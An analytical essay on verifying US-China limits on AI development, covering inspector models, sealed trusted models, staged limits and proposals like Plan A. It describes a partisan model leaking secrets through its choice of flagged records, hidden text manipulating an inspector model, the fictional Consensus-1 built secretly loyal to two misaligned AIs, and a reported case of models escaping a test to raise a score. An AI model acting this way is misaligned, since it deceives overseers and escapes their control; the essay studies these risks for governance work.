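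An open-weight model with a published training record does best on loyalty and availability. Anyone can search its training data for poisoned examples, though a rival would also have to confirm that the model was trained on those data, for instance by repeating randomly chosen parts of the training. But anyone planning to cheat can also download the model used for inspections, privately test thousands of ways to disguise a violation, and use only one that works. Restricting the model to the two governments would not prevent this, since they are the parties most likely to cheat.

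With separate inspectors, each side runs its own AI model on the same records. Neither side has to trust the other's model, and a side that wants to cheat can't test its methods against a model it has never seen. However, each model openly serves one side, so an American model might report violations that did not happen, and a Chinese one might clear every Chinese laboratory. If the models disagreed, nobody could tell from their verdicts alone which was right, so each has to cite particular records that people from both sides can examine.

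The choice of which records to flag can itself leak secrets. If a partisan model flags 1,000 records out of a million, there are so many possible selections that its choice can encode about 11,400 bits, or 1,400 characters of text. If it did this every day, it could leak about half a megabyte in a year, enough to describe many algorithms in detail. The two sides could limit the number of flags, or have people examine the flagged records on site and let only their conclusion leave the building.

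### Inspectors at the forefront of research

American officials doubted as early as 1946 that an international body, though it looks neutral, could stop countries from building atomic bombs by inspection alone. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a group including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department, rejected a ban that relied on inspectors watching national nuclear programmes. It argued that inspectors would have to police work that was peaceful at one stage and military at the next, that able scientists would not want a career policing other people's work, and that inspectors who did no research of their own would fail to recognise new dangers.

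The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and do research at the forefront of the field. It would license others to carry out harmless uses. This would also make violations easier to detect. Any country running its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what the uranium was for.

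The report supports premise 2 for an inspector that has to understand new research. It also bears on premise 4, because a body competent enough to police the field would be one of its most powerful developers, and everyone would care who controlled it. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that included penalties no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later.

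An international authority over AI could not own ideas as easily as a nuclear authority could own uranium mines, though it might own the chips instead. It would still need researchers as good as those in the laboratories it inspected, and most of them would come from the countries it was supposed to monitor.

### The approval problem

An international body would have even more trouble giving permission than ordering a halt. Carlsmith wants agreements to include a way to approve the next step in AI development once a developer can show that the step is safe. The developer would submit a safety case, an argument with supporting evidence that the system will not cause a catastrophe. Within one country, this could work much as it does for aircraft. The regulator reads manufacturers' confidential designs but does not build aircraft itself, and the manufacturers continue to compete with each other.

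A safety case shown to a rival may reveal exactly what the developer most wants to hide. If some of the reviewers come from China, or might secretly work for it, American officials will assume that any method described in the safety case will reach Beijing. They will also suspect that Beijing has a covert project ready to use it. Each review carried out as the agreement intended would then shorten the pause.

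Leaks could greatly help a covert project with 1% of the leader's computing power. Without them, it would need about 53 months to catch up at the field's old pace. Each leaked method that halved the computing power required would shorten that by 8 months, so two would bring it down to 37 months.

Carlsmith has no complete solution. An agreement could forbid all further steps, but then it would have no way to end safely. One coalition could impose limits on everyone else and approve only its own work, which would avoid the leaks but concentrate power. He also mentions more neutral reviewers and AI-assisted evaluation. An AI reviewer has one clear advantage over a human one because its operators can erase everything it has read.

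### A trusted model in a sealed environment

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a general version of this idea in the 2025 paper *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. Cryptographers have long known how two parties can compute an answer from secret data without showing each other the data. In the classic example, two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. But these methods are too slow and rigid for a question such as whether 10,000 pages of laboratory records comply with a treaty.

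Shumailov and colleagues propose using a capable AI model in place of the mathematics. Both sides first agree on the model, the question and the permitted answers. Each then supplies its confidential data to the model inside a closed computing environment. The model outputs only one of the permitted answers and retains none of the data. For the approval problem, the developer could supply its safety case and the other side its list of required tests, and the only output would be "approved" or "not approved".

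A properly sealed environment prevents a disloyal model from leaking the developer's methods, so the parties need much less trust in the model's discretion. They still depend on its honesty and competence, because it could give the wrong answer.

Rivals would also need to trust the computer running the AI. Baker and colleagues propose using small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure, and say these still need to be built. Arms controllers faced a similar problem with devices for measuring nuclear warheads. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a machine that would measure the plutonium in a closed container. Because the detailed measurements would reveal how the weapon worked, the machine would show only a green light if the contents passed agreed tests or a red light if they did not.

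The country that owned the warhead had to be sure that the machine recorded nothing except whether plutonium was present. The inspectors had to be sure that a green light meant plutonium, and that the owner had not built in a switch to turn the light green on demand. Each side therefore wanted to be the last to handle the machine. A partial solution is to build many identical copies and let the inspectors choose some at random to take home and dismantle. They use another copy for the inspection, and that copy never leaves the site.

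Random selection is even easier with an AI model, because both sides can confirm that two copies are identical bit for bit. But the copy is much harder to understand than a radiation detector. An engineer can work out what each part of a detector does, but nobody can yet do that for the billions of numbers in a large AI model.

In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a warhead-measuring device around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. They reasoned that its designers could not have foreseen this use and so had no reason to sabotage it. Rivals might similarly choose an AI model that was released before anyone proposed the agreement. The model could still generally favour its developer's country, but it is unlikely to contain a password for evading that specific treaty.

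Some problems would remain even with perfect hardware. The model can judge only the records it receives, and these may be false or contain hidden text meant to manipulate it, such as an instruction to approve whatever follows. Cryptographers can prove that their method gives the right answer, whereas a model's users have only its past performance as evidence. If the model reports a violation, the accused government will deny it, and the accuser can't publish the evidence without breaking the seal. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what happens next, such as a visit by human inspectors.

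### Consensus-1

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives an extreme example of rivals building an AI together. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each have a superintelligent AI and are close to war. The two AI systems propose a deal in which both countries replace them with a jointly built successor, Consensus-1, whose first purpose is to enforce the peace. Factories in both countries begin making chips that can run only Consensus-1, and eventually neither country can break the agreement.

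Both governments accept on the advice of their own AI systems, but neither system cares about the people it advises. The two systems distrust each other because training left them with conflicting goals, and a war might destroy them both. They therefore design Consensus-1 to serve both of them, and each can check that the other has not cheated. Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030.

Consensus-1 does very well by the standards a government would apply to its rival's technology. It is competent, will always be available, and has no secret preference for either country. But it is secretly loyal to the two AI systems that built it. Building an AI jointly protects only the parties that can check the work, which the humans in this story can't do.

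The story is fiction, and its ending follows from the assumption that both AI systems are already misaligned and far beyond human understanding. A joint project that began earlier, with models that people could still supervise, would avoid that starting point. But the danger does not depend on superintelligence. AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, so AI systems would probably help train and test any new inspector model. If an American model and a Chinese model did most of that work, their agreement would reassure the two governments only if the models had no shared reason to deceive the governments. Before anyone gave the new model control over chips, engineers from both countries would need to check it with tools that neither the American nor the Chinese model had designed.

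## Starting with limits that existing AI can support

Rivals could start with limits that people can check, use the time gained to build better tools, and then adopt limits that only those tools can check. This staged approach is the main answer to the bootstrapping problem, because it lets rivals reach a first agreement before they settle whose AI to trust. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR researcher, describes Plan A similarly, as a crude deal that governments make in a hurry and then bootstrap into a mature one.

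### A sequence of four stages

The first limits depend on companies reporting their chips and on human inspectors, who count the chips and inspect whole labs to see what the chips are doing. This requires no AI, but it does require a legal right of access that outside auditors now lack. METR recently assessed the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to show in advance why each question mattered, and it could not ask the companies to just describe how they train their models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of a METR researcher compared this to auditing a building's security by asking about unlocked doors instead of requesting the blueprints.

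Existing AI models can then assist the inspectors. The models need the records the inspectors can access, and people who can check whatever they flag. They are not ready to work alone. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office in November 2026. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

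People and their AI assistants enforce the first limits while engineers build better tools. These tools include taps on data-centre cables, sealed computers for confidential questions, and inspector models trained on disguises that fooled the assistants.

Governments might then lower the maximum size of permitted training runs as algorithms improve, or replace a blanket pause with a narrower rule that lets alignment research continue. Both sides must see the new tools work before adopting a narrower rule, because an error could let a dangerous project through.

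The first limits do not need the tools that come later, so this sequence is not circular. But it fails if the early limits collapse before those tools are ready.

### The moving frontier

Models do not stay at the frontier for long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to match earlier frontier scores. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. So anyone could download a model that scored about as well as the best closed models of early September. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

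If a closed model becomes just good enough to sort a laboratory's records, an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw should be able to do the job some months later.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. An inspector's confidential records are more like a private benchmark. Leading companies also have unreleased models that are better than anything they sell.

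Older capabilities also become cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The rate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold for another.

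Suppose it costs 30 cents to have a model read one record, and a laboratory produces a million records a day. Reading them all would cost $300,000 a day. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the daily cost drops to about $23,000 after one year and $1,800 after two. But the laboratory will probably produce more records. Epoch AI reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the number of records grew at the same rate, the daily cost after one year would be about $106,000, roughly a third of the original.

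For jobs with a fixed requirement, premise 2 therefore tends to become false within a year of a frontier model's first success. This may not hold for jobs against an adversary, because a cheaper inspector model can read each record more often but may still miss a disguise that a stronger model designed.

### What the proposals would do first

The best-known request for tools to limit AI development is *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 28, 2026. When the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever. The letter claims that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, or say whether the tools should include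 AI.

About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued that the government could make American companies slow down immediately, with "essentially no further preparation". The two claims are compatible because the letter is about the whole frontier, while the AI Futures Project is discussing only the United States. A government can send auditors into its own companies without persuading a rival government to accept them.

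The AI Futures Project offers four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The companies would still earn money but could not train new models. However, they might stockpile training data to use after the pause.

Another option is to regulate how companies divide their computing power. They might have to use 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for anything else. To keep companies from passing off capabilities work as safety research, they would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that cheated would fund its discoveries alone but share them with every competitor. This largely avoids the need for an inspector model to tell permitted research from forbidden research, which is one of its hardest tasks. But companies might keep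 their best methods out of the safety work to avoid publishing them, which would make that work less useful. The AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once the rules were working.

The government could restrict which models do AI research instead of dividing up computing power. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about one-sixth as long as the newest model can. When the newest model can handle 27-hour tasks, the nine-month-old model could handle roughly five-hour tasks.

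The nine-month rule would also help inspectors. If they could use the newest models, their AI would be at least nine months ahead of the AI doing the research. Even an open-weight model 93 days behind the frontier would be almost six months ahead, or somewhat less if companies release models long after training them. A company could cheat by secretly using a newer model, but it is easier for inspectors to establish which model is running than to judge the purpose of an experiment. They would still have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks is doable with some practice. Inspectors would probably need AI to help classify the millions of records.

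The AI Futures Project's ideal is a cap on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors with the same access as employees. In the project's example, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of AI takeover, and the cap lowers this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that means a cap of roughly 1% a month for each. If all three ran at the cap, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration allows aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Unlike a simple speed limit, the cap would reward companies for using safer but less efficient methods. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

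Plan A is a scenario with a longer and more ambitious sequence. The United States and China stop large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029, then let it resume under a ceiling that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at what Rodriguez and Cox call "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement.

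Plan A needs little help from AI in 2029 but a great deal by the mid-2030s, when AI systems would do most of the research and most of the monitoring. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a sort of bootstraps problem", because nobody would know that such capable AI was safe to use. Plan A would confine the AI systems to guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Researchers would first use them to make AI more trustworthy, and would give them more important alignment work only once that had succeeded. The plan would pause AI at a capability level well above what most restraint tasks require, and that level could be beyond the "sweet spot" if the confinement failed. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

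The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, responded to the open letter with 23 recommendations for preparing to slow down. It proposes an "if-then" rule, under which the government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Progress under this rule could still be much faster than it is today.

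Six of the recommendations concern verification. IFP wants the government and industry to form a consortium that would set up hardware for testing verification devices, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants research programmes at two government science agencies, and ways for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign countries' computing power without those countries' cooperation. Another group of recommendations would extend the American lead over China, partly through stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. IFP argues that a lead gives the United States time and leverage. However, China might see these controls as evidence that America means to win the race.

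| Proposal | First limit | Help it needs from AI | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | None yet | Not specified | Tools first, limits later |
| Pause on training | All computing power serves customers | None | Possible now |
| Shares of computing power | Minimum shares for customers and published safety research | Optional help for auditors | Trials now, strict limits by the time AI automates coding |
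| Nine-month rule | Only older models do AI research | Probably some, to classify what models are doing | Trials now, strict limits by the time AI automates coding |
| Cap on risk | A maximum monthly risk for each company | Probably some, to identify automated research | After more preparation |
| Plan A | A halt in 2029, then a rising ceiling | Little at first, then AI monitors for AI researchers | Heavy reliance by the mid-2030s |
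| IFP | None until companies cross a threshold | Not specified | Preparation now |

### What governments had done by December 2026

The US government had restricted particular models but not the pace of development. The June order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune. Neither measure stopped a company from using its best model to build the next one. The nine-month rule would instead let the public use new models before AI researchers could.

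American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement stated a principle and did not provide for inspections. IFP recommends that the United States now use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. By December 2026 the two countries had not agreed to limit AI development, so the first stage had not begun between them.

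### Political will for the first limits

Frightening events may create some of the missing political will. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training afterwards, and that Sam Altman said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself. But public alarm could also produce a poorly designed limit. IFP's example is a ban on data centres, which would prevent useful applications of AI along with dangerous research.

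China may see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China leads in many other areas, including batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. A confident, rising power might not believe that an eight-month gap threatened it, even if it did. One of Plan A's authors at the AI Futures Project conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but said the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. So each country most wants a deal when the other is ahead, unless both fear AI itself. The AI Futures Project's team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

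The United States could begin limiting AI development alone, without China's consent. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States leads China by about 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China learns so much from American models and algorithms. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too. The US government would have about a year either to persuade China to join or to resume its own development.

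### If automated research arrives first

A year may be too short, because Plan A's monitoring devices would take one to two years to prepare. Engineers would therefore need to start on them before the first limits began. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to fully automate AI research by 2028. If work on the devices began in January 2027, they would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029, perhaps after the research they were meant to monitor had sped up.

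The first limits should therefore cover automated research, while inspectors can still question the people doing it. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits will be worthwhile by the time AI has fully automated coding, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to impose such limits now. An early slowdown would use up time when AI can help less with safety, and it may reduce the American lead. But by the time everyone agreed that coding had been automated, AI might already have passed a more dangerous milestone. They all favour testing moderate limits immediately, so that officials learn how to run stricter ones.

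The choice of limit also matters. Fixed shares of computing power slow AI mostly at lower capability levels and do less once it is advanced, when the danger is greatest. The nine-month rule has more effect once AI is advanced. If AI improved three times as fast as before, nine months would bring 27 months of progress at the earlier rate, so the models doing the research would be much further behind the newest ones, which would hold back the acceleration. The rule could therefore give engineers more time when the staged approach is most likely to fail.

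### Frozen inspectors and improving covert projects

If an agreement stops declared AI from improving, the inspectors' models may stop improving too, while a covert project continues. This hardly matters at first, because the inspectors have the better AI until the covert project catches up. According to the earlier catch-up calculation, that takes years for a project with a small share of the leader's computing power.

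Stolen or published algorithms would shorten that period. Inspectors could respond by using more computing power to check each record, or by training their models on newly discovered disguises. But if the agreement let inspectors use more advanced AI than anyone else, each side would suspect the other of using it for research. The two governments would then have to solve the trust problem that the early limits had let them postpone.

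### Leaving the agreement

The collapse of an agreement to pause AI development can be more dangerous if computing capacity has kept growing during the pause. Epoch AI reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate continued through a three-year pause, the world would have about 18 times as much computing power at the end as at the start. If the agreement then failed, companies could switch much of that power from serving customers to building more advanced AI.

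Plan A's threat to destroy the data centres is supposed to prevent this. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A government might also destroy the data centres for an unrelated reason, such as believing that its rival's economy depends on them more than its own does.

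Making fewer chips would leave less computing power for a later race. A contributor to Plan A, commenting on the announcement, would rather heavily restrict the supply of computing power than greatly expand data centres, and thinks that in many cases the restrictions alone would gain 15 to 30 years. But the world would give up much of the growth that is meant to keep Plan A's deal popular.

A deliberate exit from a pause needs a test for when it is safe to continue. Under the AI Futures Project's domestic options, the United States could simply speed up again if China was about to overtake it. This protects the American lead but gives China little reason to stop, since China would know that the United States would end its pause as China caught up. An international agreement needs a way to approve the next step without revealing the developer's methods to its rivals.

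Plan A's scenario includes a dispute of this kind. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, because a model that learns after its release can acquire abilities nobody has tested. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic objected that rules in international agreements are supposed to replace this bargaining. Plan A's author replied that even this arrangement would be much better than the present one, and invited proposals for a better procedure. Governments could write such a procedure into the first agreement, before either side has a valuable discovery to defend.
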